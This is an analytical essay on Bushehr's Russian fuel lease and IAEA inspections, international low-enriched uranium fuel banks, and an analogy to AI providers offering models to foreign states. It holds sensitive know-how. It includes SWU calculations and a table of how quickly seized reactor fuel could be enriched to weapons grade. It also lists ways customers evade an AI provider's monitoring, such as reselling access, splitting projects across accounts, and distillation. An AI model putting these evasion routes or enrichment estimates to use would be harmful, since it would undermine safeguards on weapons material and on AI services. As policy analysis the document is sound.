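German contractors began building Iran's Bushehr reactor in the 1970s and abandoned it after the 1979 revolution. Russia agreed in 1995 to finish it, a project worth about $800 million according to the Arms Control Association. The United States objected, and Russia promised Washington that it would take the spent fuel back.

For years Iran had not signed an agreement to return the spent fuel. A Russian government document leaked to Greenpeace in the early 2000s showed that Minatom, Russia's atomic energy ministry, had failed to agree terms with Iran for the spent fuel, the Norwegian environmental group Bellona reported. American officials said in 2002 that they would drop their public objections if Russia took steps such as requiring the fuel's return, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia, Iran Sign Deal to Fuel Bushehr Reactor*. Negotiators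 then finished a draft under which Russia would import ten years' worth of spent fuel, but they did not sign it, Kucia reported in *Russia, Iran Finalize Spent Fuel Agreement*.

Bellona suggested that Iran may have thought Minatom would have to accept its conditions, because the ministry had already firmly promised that the fuel would leave Iran. If so, Russia's promise to Washington weakened its bargaining position with Iran. A supplier gives its customer leverage when it guarantees a result to a third party before the customer has agreed to it.

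In February 2005, Russia and Iran signed a contract covering ten years of fuel. According to RIA Novosti (2005), the deadline for returning the fuel had been the main obstacle, and President Putin had just promised President Bush that Russia would stop helping Iran if the fuel did not come back. The exact terms were confidential. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Russia would deliver about 100 tonnes six months before the reactor entered service, and that Iran would return the fuel in "around 10 years" at its own expense. NTI describes a stricter obligation, under which Iran must return the rods as soon as they are safe to transport. The difference matters because, at 20 tonnes a year, about 200 tonnes could build up during a ten-year delay.

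Iran saw how a supplier can use delay as leverage. The plant was due to open by the end of 2006, but Western officials told the Arms Control Association that Moscow was slowing the work to put pressure on Tehran. The fuel arrived a year late, and the reactor joined the grid only in 2011. When Russia delivered the fuel, its foreign ministry argued that Iran would not need its own enrichment plant in the medium term. Iran kept enriching, despite several offers of foreign fuel if it stopped.

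### How much has gone back

Russia has probably taken back very little of the plant's spent fuel, and perhaps none. In spring 2026 the head of Rosatom, the Russian state company that now runs the contract, said the plant held 72 tonnes of nuclear fuel and 210 tonnes of spent fuel (The Moscow Times, 2026).

The reactor's electricity output allows a rough check of Rosatom's figure of 210 tonnes. The reactor has generated 82.7 billion kilowatt-hours so far, according to *İran'da Buşehr Nükleer Santrali'nin birinci ünitesi yeniden faaliyetine başladı* (Akbaba, 2026). A plant like this produces about three units of heat for each unit of electricity, and a tonne of its fuel typically yields 40 to 50 gigawatt-days of heat. On those assumptions, it has used between 210 and 260 tonnes of fuel. Some of that fuel is still in the reactor, so the amount discharged should be somewhat lower, which is close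 to Rosatom's figure. If Russia had removed half of the spent fuel, the pond would hold only about 100 tonnes.

The first load of fuel is overdue for return under the published terms. It was delivered in 2007 and 2008 and was due back within ten years, by 2018 at the latest. NTI's version of the terms sets an earlier deadline, though the confidential text may allow more time. Neither side has much reason to hurry, since Iran pays for the return shipments and Russia is short of reprocessing capacity. Russia has also kept supplying fresh fuel, so Putin's threat to stop helping has had no visible effect on the spent fuel in the pond.

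At 1 percent, 210 tonnes of spent fuel contains about 2.1 tonnes of plutonium, or some 260 significant quantities. Iran can't use this plutonium without a reprocessing plant. But the take-back clause was supposed to remove it, so for now the safety of the arrangement depends on inspection.

### How inspectors would notice a missing assembly

Reactors are fairly easy to inspect because the fuel comes in large numbered pieces. Inspectors compare the supplier's shipping records with the recipient's receipts, count the assemblies in storage and in the cooling pond, and check that the seals are intact. Cameras record movements between visits. To check that nobody has swapped a spent assembly for a dummy, inspectors can look for the faint blue glow that radiation from spent fuel produces in water. An enrichment plant is much harder to inspect because uranium flows through it as a gas and inspectors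 must allow for measurement errors.

The IAEA's timeliness goals require it to check a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium every month, plutonium in spent fuel every three months, and low-enriched uranium every year. The agency bases these intervals on the time a state would need to turn the material into bomb components. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the estimates assume that the state already has every facility it needs for the conversion, has tested the process, and has built the non-nuclear parts of the bomb.

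Inspectors visit Bushehr every three months, in line with the goal for spent fuel. In late 2012 an IAEA report disclosed that Iran had unloaded the reactor's fuel into the pond only months after the reactor reached full power. The Moscow Times' *Report Bushehr Plant Suffers New Setback* quoted a diplomat who called the move unforeseen. The cause was unclear and may have been a technical fault. But a state would also unload fuel early to obtain plutonium better suited to weapons, so the episode was a fair test of whether inspectors would notice, and they did.

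### Bushehr during the attacks on Iran

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Even so, inspectors were back at Bushehr by the end of August, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). By February 2026 Iran had let them into every undamaged facility except a power plant in the early stages of construction, but into none of the damaged ones.

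The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Iran reported strikes on the Bushehr site on four dates in March and April, and satellite images confirmed damage to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor. Nuclear Engineering International (2026) reported that Rosatom evacuated nearly all its staff, leaving 20 managers and safety operators, but the reactor kept running. Iran can evidently operate the plant for months with hardly any Russians there, though it still needs Russian fuel. In November, Press TV's *Rosatom to increase personnel at Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant to 300* (2026) reported plans for a much larger Russian staff. The reactor returned to the grid on 24 November after refuelling, according to TASS's *Bushehr NPP's Unit 1 reconnected to Iran's power grid after refuelling*.

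IAEA inspectors visited Bushehr on 1–3 June and again on 12–15 September, but they have seen no other Iranian nuclear facility since the February attacks. Iran says normal inspections are untenable while the United States threatens its nuclear sites, and it has a real worry that information from inspections could help someone choose targets. The IAEA's director general replied that a state can't make its treaty obligations conditional on the removal of threats. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*).

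Bushehr may have stayed open to inspectors because it is a Russian plant running on Russian fuel. Operators have to break IAEA seals to load the fuel, and if they did so without inspectors present, Iran would have to explain itself to Moscow as well as to the agency. Iran also loses little by admitting inspectors there, since the plant's fuel is the least useful material Iran has for a bomb.

### What the fuel is worth to a bomb maker

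The separative-work formula gives each batch of uranium a value that depends on its enrichment. If x is the share of uranium-235, the value of one kilogram is

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)).

A plant takes in F kilograms of feed and turns it into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste, which engineers call tails. The work is the value that comes out minus the value that went in:

SWU = P·V(product) + W·V(tails) − F·V(feed).

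All the uranium-235 in the feed ends up in either the product or the tails, and this determines how much feed is needed. Natural uranium is 0.711 percent uranium-235. To make one kilogram at 90 percent with tails of 0.3 percent, a plant needs 218 kilograms of natural uranium and leaves 217 kilograms of tails. The product and tails terms are then about 1.8 and 1,253.8, and subtracting the feed term of about 1,062.6 gives 193 SWU.

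Now suppose the feed is 4.5 percent fuel, the grade that Bushehr uses according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), and that the plant strips it only down to natural grade. The plant then needs 23.6 kilograms of feed and 1.8 + 109.9 − 65.5, or about 46 SWU. The fuel supplier has already put 6.2 SWU into each kilogram of that feed, which accounts for the other 147 SWU, or about three quarters of the total of 193.

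One significant quantity, 25 kilograms of uranium-235, is contained in 27.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. The table shows what it takes to produce that much in a plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year, about 4 percent of the capacity needed to fuel Bushehr.

| Starting material | Uranium-235 left in the tails | Feed needed | Work | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 0.3 percent | 6,060 kg | 5,360 SWU | about 390 days |
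| 4.5 percent reactor fuel | 0.711 percent | 655 kg | 1,280 SWU | about 94 days |
| 4.5 percent reactor fuel | 2 percent | 980 kg | 880 SWU | about 64 days |
| 60 percent uranium | 0.711 percent | 42 kg | 114 SWU | about 8 days |

Judging by the weight of the first shipment, 655 kilograms is less than the weight of two of the 163 fuel assemblies in Bushehr's reactor. These times leave out the weeks a state would need to turn the pellets into gas, rearrange centrifuges set up to make reactor fuel, and turn the enriched gas into metal.

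Checking low-enriched fuel once a year is therefore too infrequent in a state that has an enrichment plant. Quarterly visits, as at Bushehr, are better, but the 94 days needed for enrichment is barely longer than the gap between visits, and a state with fuel to spare could finish in 64. The same plant would need more than a year to enrich one significant quantity of natural uranium.

Reactor fuel is almost useless to a bomb maker without an enrichment plant, and most useful to a state with a small hidden one. A plant with a capacity of 1,280 SWU a year would need more than four years and six tonnes of feed to produce a significant quantity from natural uranium, but only one year and a few hundred kilograms of feed if it started from reactor fuel. A plant too small to be much of a threat by itself therefore becomes one when the state can also seize fuel from a reactor.

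The IAEA estimated that, just before the June 2025 attacks, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, enough for about ten significant quantities. It also had about six tonnes of its own uranium enriched to as much as 5 percent. Using the Russian fuel at Bushehr would have been slower and far more visible than using either stockpile, so Iran's restraint there is weak evidence that a lease prevents conversion.

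The IAEA no longer knows where Iran's stockpile is or how many centrifuges the country has. Since February 2021, it has had no access to the workshops that make them. One day before the first attacks, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, but inspectors have never seen it, and as of November 2026 the agency still did not know its exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Even with a perfect count of the fuel assemblies at Bushehr, a supplier cannot judge how quickly the recipient could use them unless inspectors also have access to the rest of the country. The IAEA's Additional Protocol was designed to give inspectors this much broader access, and a supplier could make it a condition of each new fuel delivery. Russia continued to deliver fuel after Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021.

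## Backing a supply promise with a reserve of fuel

A fuel lease leaves the recipient dependent on one supplier. Bushehr's first fuel arrived a year late, by some accounts because Moscow wanted to put pressure on Tehran. If it works, a fuel bank weakens that kind of pressure because another party holds uranium in reserve and promises it to states that lose their supply for political reasons.

In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that governments give uranium to an international agency, which would store it and allocate it for peaceful use. Little came of this until 2003, when Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, called for arrangements that would assure fuel supplies while limiting the spread of enrichment and reprocessing plants. About twelve proposals followed within four years, according to Rauf (2015), who coordinated the agency's work on the subject until 2012. The most independent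 of the schemes that survived is the IAEA Low Enriched Uranium (LEU) Bank in Kazakhstan.

### A reactor core's worth of uranium in Kazakhstan

The bank holds 90 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process, in 60 steel cylinders at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen. The IAEA owns and controls the material, while Kazakhstan is responsible for its safety and security. The stock would fill the core of one typical 1,000-megawatt light-water reactor, or refuel it three times, according to Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational*. About two-thirds of the weight is uranium, so each refuelling would get about 20 tonnes of uranium, about the same as one at Bushehr.

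The money came from outside the agency's regular budget. In 2006 NTI offered $50 million, donated by the investor Warren Buffett, if IAEA member states raised another $100 million and the agency's Board of Governors approved the plan. The United States pledged $49.5 million, the European Union €25 million, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates $10 million each, and Norway $5 million. The pledges were complete by March 2009, but the Board didn't approve the bank until 3 December 2010, and NTI extended its deadline three times. Donors expected the $150 million to buy the uranium and cover running costs until 2036.

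Filling the bank took another nine years. Kazakhstan offered to host it, but negotiating a host agreement with the IAEA took nearly three and a half years. Rauf blamed the delay on both sides' inexperience and the agency's demands. Under the agreement, signed in August 2015, Kazakhstan leases the storage building to the IAEA for one euro a year, and the plant's staff may enter without permission only in an emergency. The French company Orano delivered 32 cylinders in October 2019, and Kazatomprom, Kazakhstan's state uranium company, delivered the other 28 that December. Kazatomprom's uranium came from Kazakhstan, but a Russian plant enriched it.

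### What a state must do to get the uranium

A state can apply only if exceptional circumstances have interrupted the supply of low-enriched uranium to one of its power plants. The sponsors had political interruptions in mind. According to Yudin (2011), in *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, a state doesn't qualify if its utility failed to pay, if the supplier's plant broke down, or if suppliers stopped deliveries because the state breached its non-proliferation commitments.

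The state must also have failed to get uranium on the commercial market, from another government or by any other means. This condition is hard to meet because a state that loses one supplier can usually turn to another. Companies in China, France, Russia and the United States sell enrichment, as does Urenco. The state can draw on the bank only if every supplier refuses or has no uranium to spare. Suppliers are most likely to refuse together when they suspect a state of seeking a bomb, and such a state will probably fail the next condition.

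The recipient needs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which puts all its nuclear material in peaceful use under IAEA inspection. The agency's latest annual safeguards report must have concluded that the state has not diverted any declared material, and the agency's Board must not be considering any question about the state's safeguards. The state does not have to adopt the Additional Protocol or promise to give up enrichment.

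If the state qualifies, the IAEA's Director General decides on the release without a vote of the Board. The reserve at Angarsk follows the same rule. Anton Khlopkov, in his study of the Russian schemes in Yudin's volume, explains that the Board might include the governments that had cut off the applicant, and they could try to block the delivery. The Board keeps some indirect influence, however, because an open safeguards question disqualifies an applicant. As Harvey argues in *From Theory to Reality*, the Board could throw out a spurious accusation by majority vote. Until it did, though, the applicant would be ineligible, and its reactor might run short of fuel.

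Finally, the state signs a supply agreement and pays the full cost of replacing what it takes. Before the purchase, Rauf expected the whole stock, with its cylinders and delivery, to cost at least $130 million, which would put one refuelling at more than $40 million. The state takes ownership at the Ulba plant, and it pays for transport from there and is liable for it. It promises to use the uranium only at the power plant that lost its supply. It also needs the IAEA's agreement before enriching the uranium further, sending it abroad, or reprocessing the spent fuel.

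These promises matter most where the recipient has an enrichment plant and could enrich the uranium further to bomb grade. The bank doesn't exclude such states, and relies on inspectors to detect any that break their promises.

### Uranium hexafluoride won't run a reactor

A state that meets every condition receives cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, which it can't put in its reactor. Another plant has to turn the hexafluoride into fuel assemblies made for that type of reactor, because the bank has no fuel factory and no stock of finished assemblies.

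This limits the bank's usefulness when one supplier both enriches the uranium and makes the fuel, as Russia does for the reactors it exports. If that supplier stops deliveries, the recipient first has to find another company able and willing to make the right fuel assemblies. Such a company could probably buy enriched uranium on the market as well, so the recipient might not need the bank. If no such company exists, the recipient can't use the bank's uranium. The bank is therefore most useful to a state that still has a fuel maker but can't obtain enriched uranium for it.

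Delivery also takes time. Orano's shipment to Kazakhstan took more than four weeks by truck, ship and train, and a shipment out would take about as long before fabrication could start. Harvey describes a 2006 Japanese proposal that could have covered this gap. States would have reported their spare capacity at each stage of fuel supply, including fabrication, to the IAEA, so that the agency could match it with a state in need. The British government has also suggested that its own guarantee, described below, might one day cover fabrication.

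### Buying uranium that no government could recall

Uranium often comes with conditions, which officials call "flags", set by the country that mined or enriched it. A common flag forbids passing the material to another country without the original supplier's consent, and it still applies after the uranium is resold.

Flagged uranium, which carries supplier consent rights, would have undermined the bank. A supplier government could have vetoed a release that the Director General had approved, even if its own cutoff had caused the request. ElBaradei therefore announced in 2009 that the IAEA would buy through open tender from vendors able to supply uranium without conditions that conflicted with the bank's purpose. Some supplier states later argued that the agency should respect any consent rights attached to what it bought.

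The agency's staff refused, according to Rauf. They pointed out that Russia had already agreed to let the IAEA pass on uranium from the Angarsk reserve on the agency's own terms. The IAEA's Statute also supported their position. As Rautenbach, the agency's legal adviser, had noted in 2006, it bars political, economic or military conditions on the agency's assistance that are incompatible with the Statute. The model supply agreement still mentions the agency's obligations to the states where the uranium originated, but the staff read that clause as giving those states no veto.

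This policy addresses the supplier's commitment problem, because a government that has transferred the uranium outright to a third party can no longer withhold it. The recipient still needs consent to enrich or re-export the material, but that consent comes from the IAEA, under terms that Rauf considers stricter than any national export control.

Transit countries have some of the power that the IAEA kept out of the contracts, because Kazakhstan has no ocean port and the routes that the IAEA has arranged run through Russia and China. Russia promised in a 2015 transit agreement with the IAEA that the cargo would be free from interference, and the IAEA signed a similar agreement with China in 2017. A state cut off by Russia could ask for delivery through China, but either government could still hold up a train despite its agreement.

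### Russia's reserve and enrichment centre at Angarsk

Russia offers two schemes at Angarsk, in Siberia. One is a reserve like the bank in Kazakhstan. Russia finished stocking the Angarsk reserve in late 2010 and pays for its upkeep. It contains 120 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, enriched to between 2 and 4.95 percent. Officially this is two reactor loads, but it would be about one and a third by the measure the IAEA uses for its own bank.

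The conditions for a release are similar, and the Director General again decides. The agreement that Yudin reprints obliges Russia to issue the export permits and deliver the uranium to St Petersburg, where ownership passes to the IAEA and almost at once to the recipient, which pays the market price. Until that transfer, Russia owns the uranium and keeps it on Russian territory. Either side can end the agreement with a year's notice. The reserve may reassure a state that fears a cutoff by an American or European supplier, but it is little reassurance to one that fears a cutoff by Russia.

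The International Uranium Enrichment Center, also at Angarsk, is a company in which other states can buy shares. Kazakhstan was a founder, and Ukraine and Armenia joined later. A 10 percent stake entitles the holder to 60,000 separative work units a year, a vote and a share of any dividends. The stake doesn't include centrifuge technology, and shareholders' specialists have no access to it. Khlopkov's figures imply that 60,000 units is about half of what one large reactor needs each year. Ukraine had fifteen reactors when it joined, so its guarantee covered a small part of its needs.

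The centre owned no centrifuges either, which Khlopkov calls its most serious shortcoming. It reserved capacity at a neighbouring Russian plant. Shareholders could learn about the company's business, but the Russian state still ran the centrifuges. By early 2011 the centre had completed only one delivery contract.

### The British guarantee and the American stockpile

Britain guarantees existing contracts and holds no uranium for the purpose. Under its Nuclear Fuel Assurance, which the IAEA's Board approved in March 2011, the supplier's government, the recipient's government and the IAEA sign an agreement alongside a commercial contract. The supplier's government promises not to obstruct deliveries, and the IAEA confirms that the recipient is a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and is meeting its safeguards obligations. Any supplier state may use the same model.

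The agreement, published in the IAEA's *Communication dated 19 May 2011 received from the Resident Representative* (2011), leaves the supplier considerable room to stop deliveries. The government can revoke an export licence if its international obligations or its published export standards, which include its own legislation, require it to. A parliament could therefore interrupt deliveries by passing a new sanctions law, without breaking the agreement. The promise lasts at most three years, while a reactor may run for sixty. After the promise expires, the recipient remains bound by the restrictions on enriching, reprocessing or re-exporting the material, and must still return the material if it breaks them.

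Harvey points out that no court could enforce such a promise. He expects the IAEA's involvement to make the promise politically harder to break, because a government that stopped deliveries to a state the agency had certified would appear to be acting for purely political reasons. That may restrain a government that cares about its reputation as a supplier, but it would do less in a serious quarrel, when the government might want the recipient to know that its reasons were political.

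The American Assured Fuel Supply, the largest of the four reserves, took effect in August 2011. It holds about 230 tonnes of low-enriched uranium that the United States made by diluting surplus weapons material. American and foreign buyers can request fuel if their supply is disrupted and they can't obtain uranium on the market. The US Department of Energy decides on requests, and a foreign buyer's country generally needs a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, so this reserve is the least reassuring of the four for a state worried about depending on the United States.

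| Scheme | What stands behind it | When it applies | Who decides | How a government could still stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA LEU Bank | 90 tonnes of hexafluoride, owned by the IAEA | Exceptional disruption and no other source | IAEA Director General | Hold up a shipment in transit, for instance in Russia or China |
| Angarsk reserve | 120 tonnes of hexafluoride, owned by Russia | Disruption without a technical or commercial cause | IAEA Director General | Russia refuses to deliver, or ends the agreement with a year's notice |
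| British guarantee | A promise not to obstruct a contract | Throughout the contract, for up to three years | Supplier's government, with IAEA confirmation of eligibility | Change its export law or let the promise expire |
| American Assured Fuel Supply | About 230 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, owned by the US government | Disruption and no market source | US Department of Energy | Refuse the request |

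### Why Non-Aligned states objected

Many of the states meant to benefit from these schemes distrusted them. The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of more than 100 mostly African, Asian and Latin American countries, based its case on Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Its members understand this right to include enrichment. At a treaty meeting in 2009, they rejected any attempt to discourage peaceful activities because of their "alleged 'sensitivity'", according to Harvey's *The Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel Reserve at Angarsk*. A year later they warned against using fuel proposals as a pretext for blocking the transfer of technology.

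Critics objected partly to the conditions. Several early proposals would have supplied fuel only to states that gave up enrichment, and the first British version required the Additional Protocol, which is optional under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Critics also feared that even a voluntary scheme would weaken the right to enrich over time, since suppliers could eventually ask why a state with guaranteed fuel needed its own enrichment plant.

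The other objection was that suppliers would keep control. Yudin records a suspicion that they wanted to form a "cartel", corner the market, and add a second kind of discrimination to a treaty that already divides states into those allowed nuclear weapons and those not. On this view, a fuel bank would leave poorer states permanently dependent on suppliers while presenting the arrangement as a favour.

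The sponsors met most of the objections by dropping the conditions that had prompted them. Russia removed a clause limiting its enrichment centre to states without enrichment plants, after Argentina, Australia, Canada, Kazakhstan, South Africa and Ukraine indicated that they would not give up the right to enrich. Britain dropped the Additional Protocol requirement. Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* reports that, under the plan for the IAEA bank, receiving uranium "shall not require giving up the right" to a national fuel cycle. The American ambassador to the agency called the bank a "modest but important step" that would protect every state's rights, according to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *IAEA agrees on establishment of int’l nuclear fuel bank* (2010).

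The agency's staff defended the word "sensitivity" by replying that the Board itself had long classed enrichment and reprocessing as sensitive. An NTI official added that one government could acquire the technology innocently and a later one misuse it. That is a good reason for caution, but it confirms the critics' suspicion about the sponsors' purpose. A State Department official told Horner that non-proliferation was what mattered most to the United States, while other supporters regarded the bank as an insurance policy. Harvey, who favours such schemes, concedes that the critics were right about what the sponsors wanted.

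The concessions softened the opposition but did not win it over. In November 2009 the Board approved the Angarsk reserve by 23 votes to 8, with 3 abstentions. A year later it approved the IAEA bank by 28 votes to none, with 6 abstentions. Of the eight countries that had opposed the Angarsk reserve, Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela abstained, Pakistan was absent, and Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia had left the Board. Resistance also came from outside the Non-Aligned Movement, from Argentina and Brazil, which have small enrichment plants of their own to protect.

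The sponsors had a weaker answer to concerns about control. The IAEA bank holds a reserve outside suppliers' control, but suppliers still do almost all the world's enrichment. Germany proposed an enrichment plant on land that a host state would hand over to IAEA administration, though the companies supplying the centrifuges would still have kept the technology secret. Austria went further and suggested eventually putting all civilian enrichment under a single international fuel bank. Harvey thought neither proposal was likely to be approved soon. The schemes that succeeded did not interfere with the market or its owners.

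### A reserve that nobody has used

The IAEA described its bank from the start as "designed to be used rarely". *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, in The Astana Times, reports that no state had requested any of the uranium when the Ulba plant last commented publicly. *Безопасность, не вызывающая сомнений* (Вологодская, 2026), a January newspaper report from Kazakhstan, also describes a full store of 60 cylinders. Inspectors checked 24 of them in 2023 and the other 36 in 2024, using ultrasound to avoid emptying and refilling them. Regular certification keeps the cylinders legally fit for international transport, and the bank could not respond quickly without it.

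The bank has recently attracted attention because Kazakhstan has told the IAEA's director general that it is willing to take Iran's highly enriched uranium under a deal with the United States, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Kazakhstan ready to store Irans enriched uranium*. Specialists cited in Al Bayan's *بنك الوقود النووي في كازخستان* say that the bank would first need a separate legal framework, new facilities and new money.

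One explanation for the lack of requests is that the market makes the bank unnecessary. In 2015, Rauf counted more than 380 reactor refuellings a year, and the world had more enrichment capacity than buyers needed. A state that lost one supplier could find another, and would then be ineligible to use the bank. No state is known to have withdrawn fuel even after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine disrupted the nuclear fuel trade.

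The other explanation is deterrence. A supplier gains less from threatening a cutoff if its customer can get uranium elsewhere, so the bank might prevent the disruptions that would lead to its use. The lack of withdrawals fits both explanations equally well. Evidence for deterrence would have to be something else, such as a supplier dropping a threat because of the bank, or a government citing the bank when deciding to rely on imports.

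The bank is probably too small to have a strong deterrent effect. Three refuellings could keep one reactor running for several years while its owner looked for another supplier, but would do little for a country with fifteen reactors, or for several customers of the same supplier at once. The uranium also doesn't help a country whose supplier withholds finished fuel assemblies. The market is therefore a better explanation for the lack of requests. The strict conditions also contribute, because they exclude states such as Iran that have had the most political trouble with their suppliers.

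Like fire insurance, a reserve can be worth having even if it is never used. This one is cheap to keep because most of the $150 million bought uranium that the IAEA could sell again. It gives real protection to a small country with one or two reactors and an independent fuel maker. The protection would be wider if the bank also held finished fuel assemblies for the most common reactor designs, or had contracts with fuel makers to produce them on request.

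## Giving other countries AI as a service

Uranium keeps for decades, so a fuel bank can buy it when relations are good and supply it during a dispute. Nobody can stockpile an AI service this way, because the provider's computers produce each answer on request. A reserve of AI would have to contain a model's weights and enough chips to run them, and whoever held both could use them for much more than keeping essential services such as hospitals running. A state that wants to rely on a foreign model needs to know where the weights are, who operates the machines and who could shut them down.

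### What an API provider keeps

Suppose a hospital in Kenya uses an American company's model to summarise patient records. The hospital's software sends a record and an instruction over the internet, along with a secret key that identifies the hospital's account. The provider's computers check the key and the account's remaining allowance, and a filter, usually a smaller program, checks for forbidden requests. The model, running on the provider's chips, then writes the summary. Another filter may check the summary before the provider returns it and stores a copy of the exchange.

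The provider keeps the logs of customers' exchanges with the model as well as the weights. By reviewing weeks of logs, it can spot a worrying project made up of requests that each looked harmless. It can ban a new subject for every customer overnight. It can also cap how much each customer uses, which matters because a model that finds software flaws is far more threatening at a million requests a day than at a hundred. The provider can require customers to prove their identity, and it can close their accounts.

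The provider can also change the service without cutting off access, by substituting a weaker model or adding filters. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that an interface can hide such layers. A customer may therefore not know whether a refusal comes from the model or from something in front of it.

These controls have gaps. A filter can check the text of a request but not its purpose. A customer can resell access to someone the provider would have turned away, or spread one project over many accounts. Large customers sometimes negotiate quick deletion of their logs, which protects their privacy but also destroys the evidence a monitor would need. Customers also keep the answers and can use them for distillation.

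The recipient's exposure is harder to limit. The provider normally has to decrypt a request to process it, so its systems, and potentially its staff, can read what a foreign ministry or hospital sends. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, requires American providers to hand over data they control when they receive a valid legal order, even if they store it abroad.

The other arrangements pass on progressively more. The last row of the table describes a proposal that nobody has yet built.

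| Arrangement | Where the weights are | What the provider still controls | Who can switch it off | Who can read the recipient's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API account | Provider's machines | Filters, logs, volume, admission, model version | Provider or its government | Provider, and its government by legal order |
| National service contract | Provider's machines | The same, within the contract's terms | Provider or its government, perhaps after notice | The same, plus the recipient's own administrators |
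| Provider-run data centre in the recipient's country | Recipient's territory | Filters, logs, accounts and updates | Provider remotely; host government by cutting power or seizing the site | Provider, its government by legal order, and the host government if it can compel the operator |
| Licensed local operator | Operator's machines | Licence terms, inspections and future models | Operator or host government | Operator and host government |
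| Published weights | Anyone's machines | Future models only | Whoever runs the machines | Whoever runs the machines |
| Shared model on tamper-resistant chips (proposed) | Inside the chips | Rules agreed in advance | Depends on the design; possibly nobody abroad | The user only |

### Tiers of access, and who admits customers

A provider that knows its customers can give some of them more access than others. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic released Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to selected partners under a programme called Project Glasswing. OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. Both companies give their strongest cyber tools to organisations that defend important software, so that defenders can fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools.

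Access tiers can differ more in their filters than in the strength of the model. According to PCWPlus.hu's *A Fehér Ház döntheti el, ki használhatja a legerősebb AI-modelleket*, Glasswing's partners receive Mythos 5, which is similar in capability to the widely available Fable 5 but lacks some of its cyber restrictions.

At first the companies chose their own partners. That began to change in June 2026, when OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group whose names it had shared with the government. It did so at the government's request and objected to making the practice permanent (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*). In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now deciding which companies could use the newest models, according to a report republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access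 to frontier AI models* (2026). Glasswing and Daybreak might in future need government approval for their partners.

The White House denied this. An official told CNBC that cooperation was voluntary and that companies still decided when and how widely to release their models, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026). Sources also disagree about the role of Gold Eagle, a programme that the government launched that month. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the shift to it, but Kyunghyang Shinmun's *백악관, 사이버 보안 민관협력 허브 '골드이글' 출범* (2026) describes it as a hub where government and industry exchange information about software flaws and developers may submit models for testing if they wish.

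The two versions can be reconciled, because a company can comply voluntarily and still have little choice. In June the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two newest models, and after that a developer would be unlikely to admit a partner over the government's objection. The American government probably has a veto in practice, though its legal basis is unclear.

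This means a foreign state may have to satisfy both a company and Washington before the engineers who protect its power grid can have the strongest defensive tools. A state can read the conditions of the IAEA's fuel bank years before it needs the uranium. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggests that American companies seeking a place in the administration's "trusted partner" programme had no such clear conditions to read, and a foreign ministry is unlikely to have had clearer ones.

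### A contract for a whole country

A government can also buy access on behalf of its schools, hospitals and ministries. In February 2025, for example, OpenAI and Estonia announced that secondary-school pupils would get an education version of ChatGPT from that September. Such deals give the state a lower price and one set of rules, and give the provider a large customer that can vouch for its users.

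A national contract can offer more than an ordinary account, such as six months' notice before the service ends, reserved capacity for the country, continued access to an old model while hospitals retest their software, and data storage within the country's borders. But the provider keeps the weights. If it breaks the contract, the state can sue for money, but a payment won't restart a benefits office that relied on the service.

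Contracts also commonly excuse a provider that stops service on its own government's orders. The British nuclear fuel guarantee has the same weakness, since the supplier's parliament can interrupt deliveries by changing the law. A careful recipient would ask the supplier's government to sign the contract alongside the company and to limit its own grounds for intervening. The recipient would also keep a second provider under contract and periodically test switching to it, since an untested backup may not work when it is needed.

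Storing data locally only partly protects privacy. Engineers abroad may still have access to the machines, and the CLOUD Act covers data that an American company controls, wherever it is stored. The contract may also expose citizens to their own government. For example, an employer that administers the accounts of teachers or civil servants may be able to read their chat history.

### A data centre on the recipient's soil

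Hosting the machines in the recipient's country gives its government some leverage over the provider. The government controls the land, electricity and police, so a provider that ends the service might lose its buildings and hardware. Users also get faster answers, and sensitive data can stay in the country. But if the provider still operates the system, it controls the accounts, filters, logs and software updates, and can cut off its customers remotely.

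The largest example is an AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which President Trump and the president of the United Arab Emirates announced in May 2025. Its planned capacity is five gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. G42, an Emirati technology company chaired by the country's national security adviser, is building it. The US Commerce Department said American companies would operate the data centres and sell cloud services from them across the region. In the first project, Stargate UAE, G42 agreed to build a one-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026.

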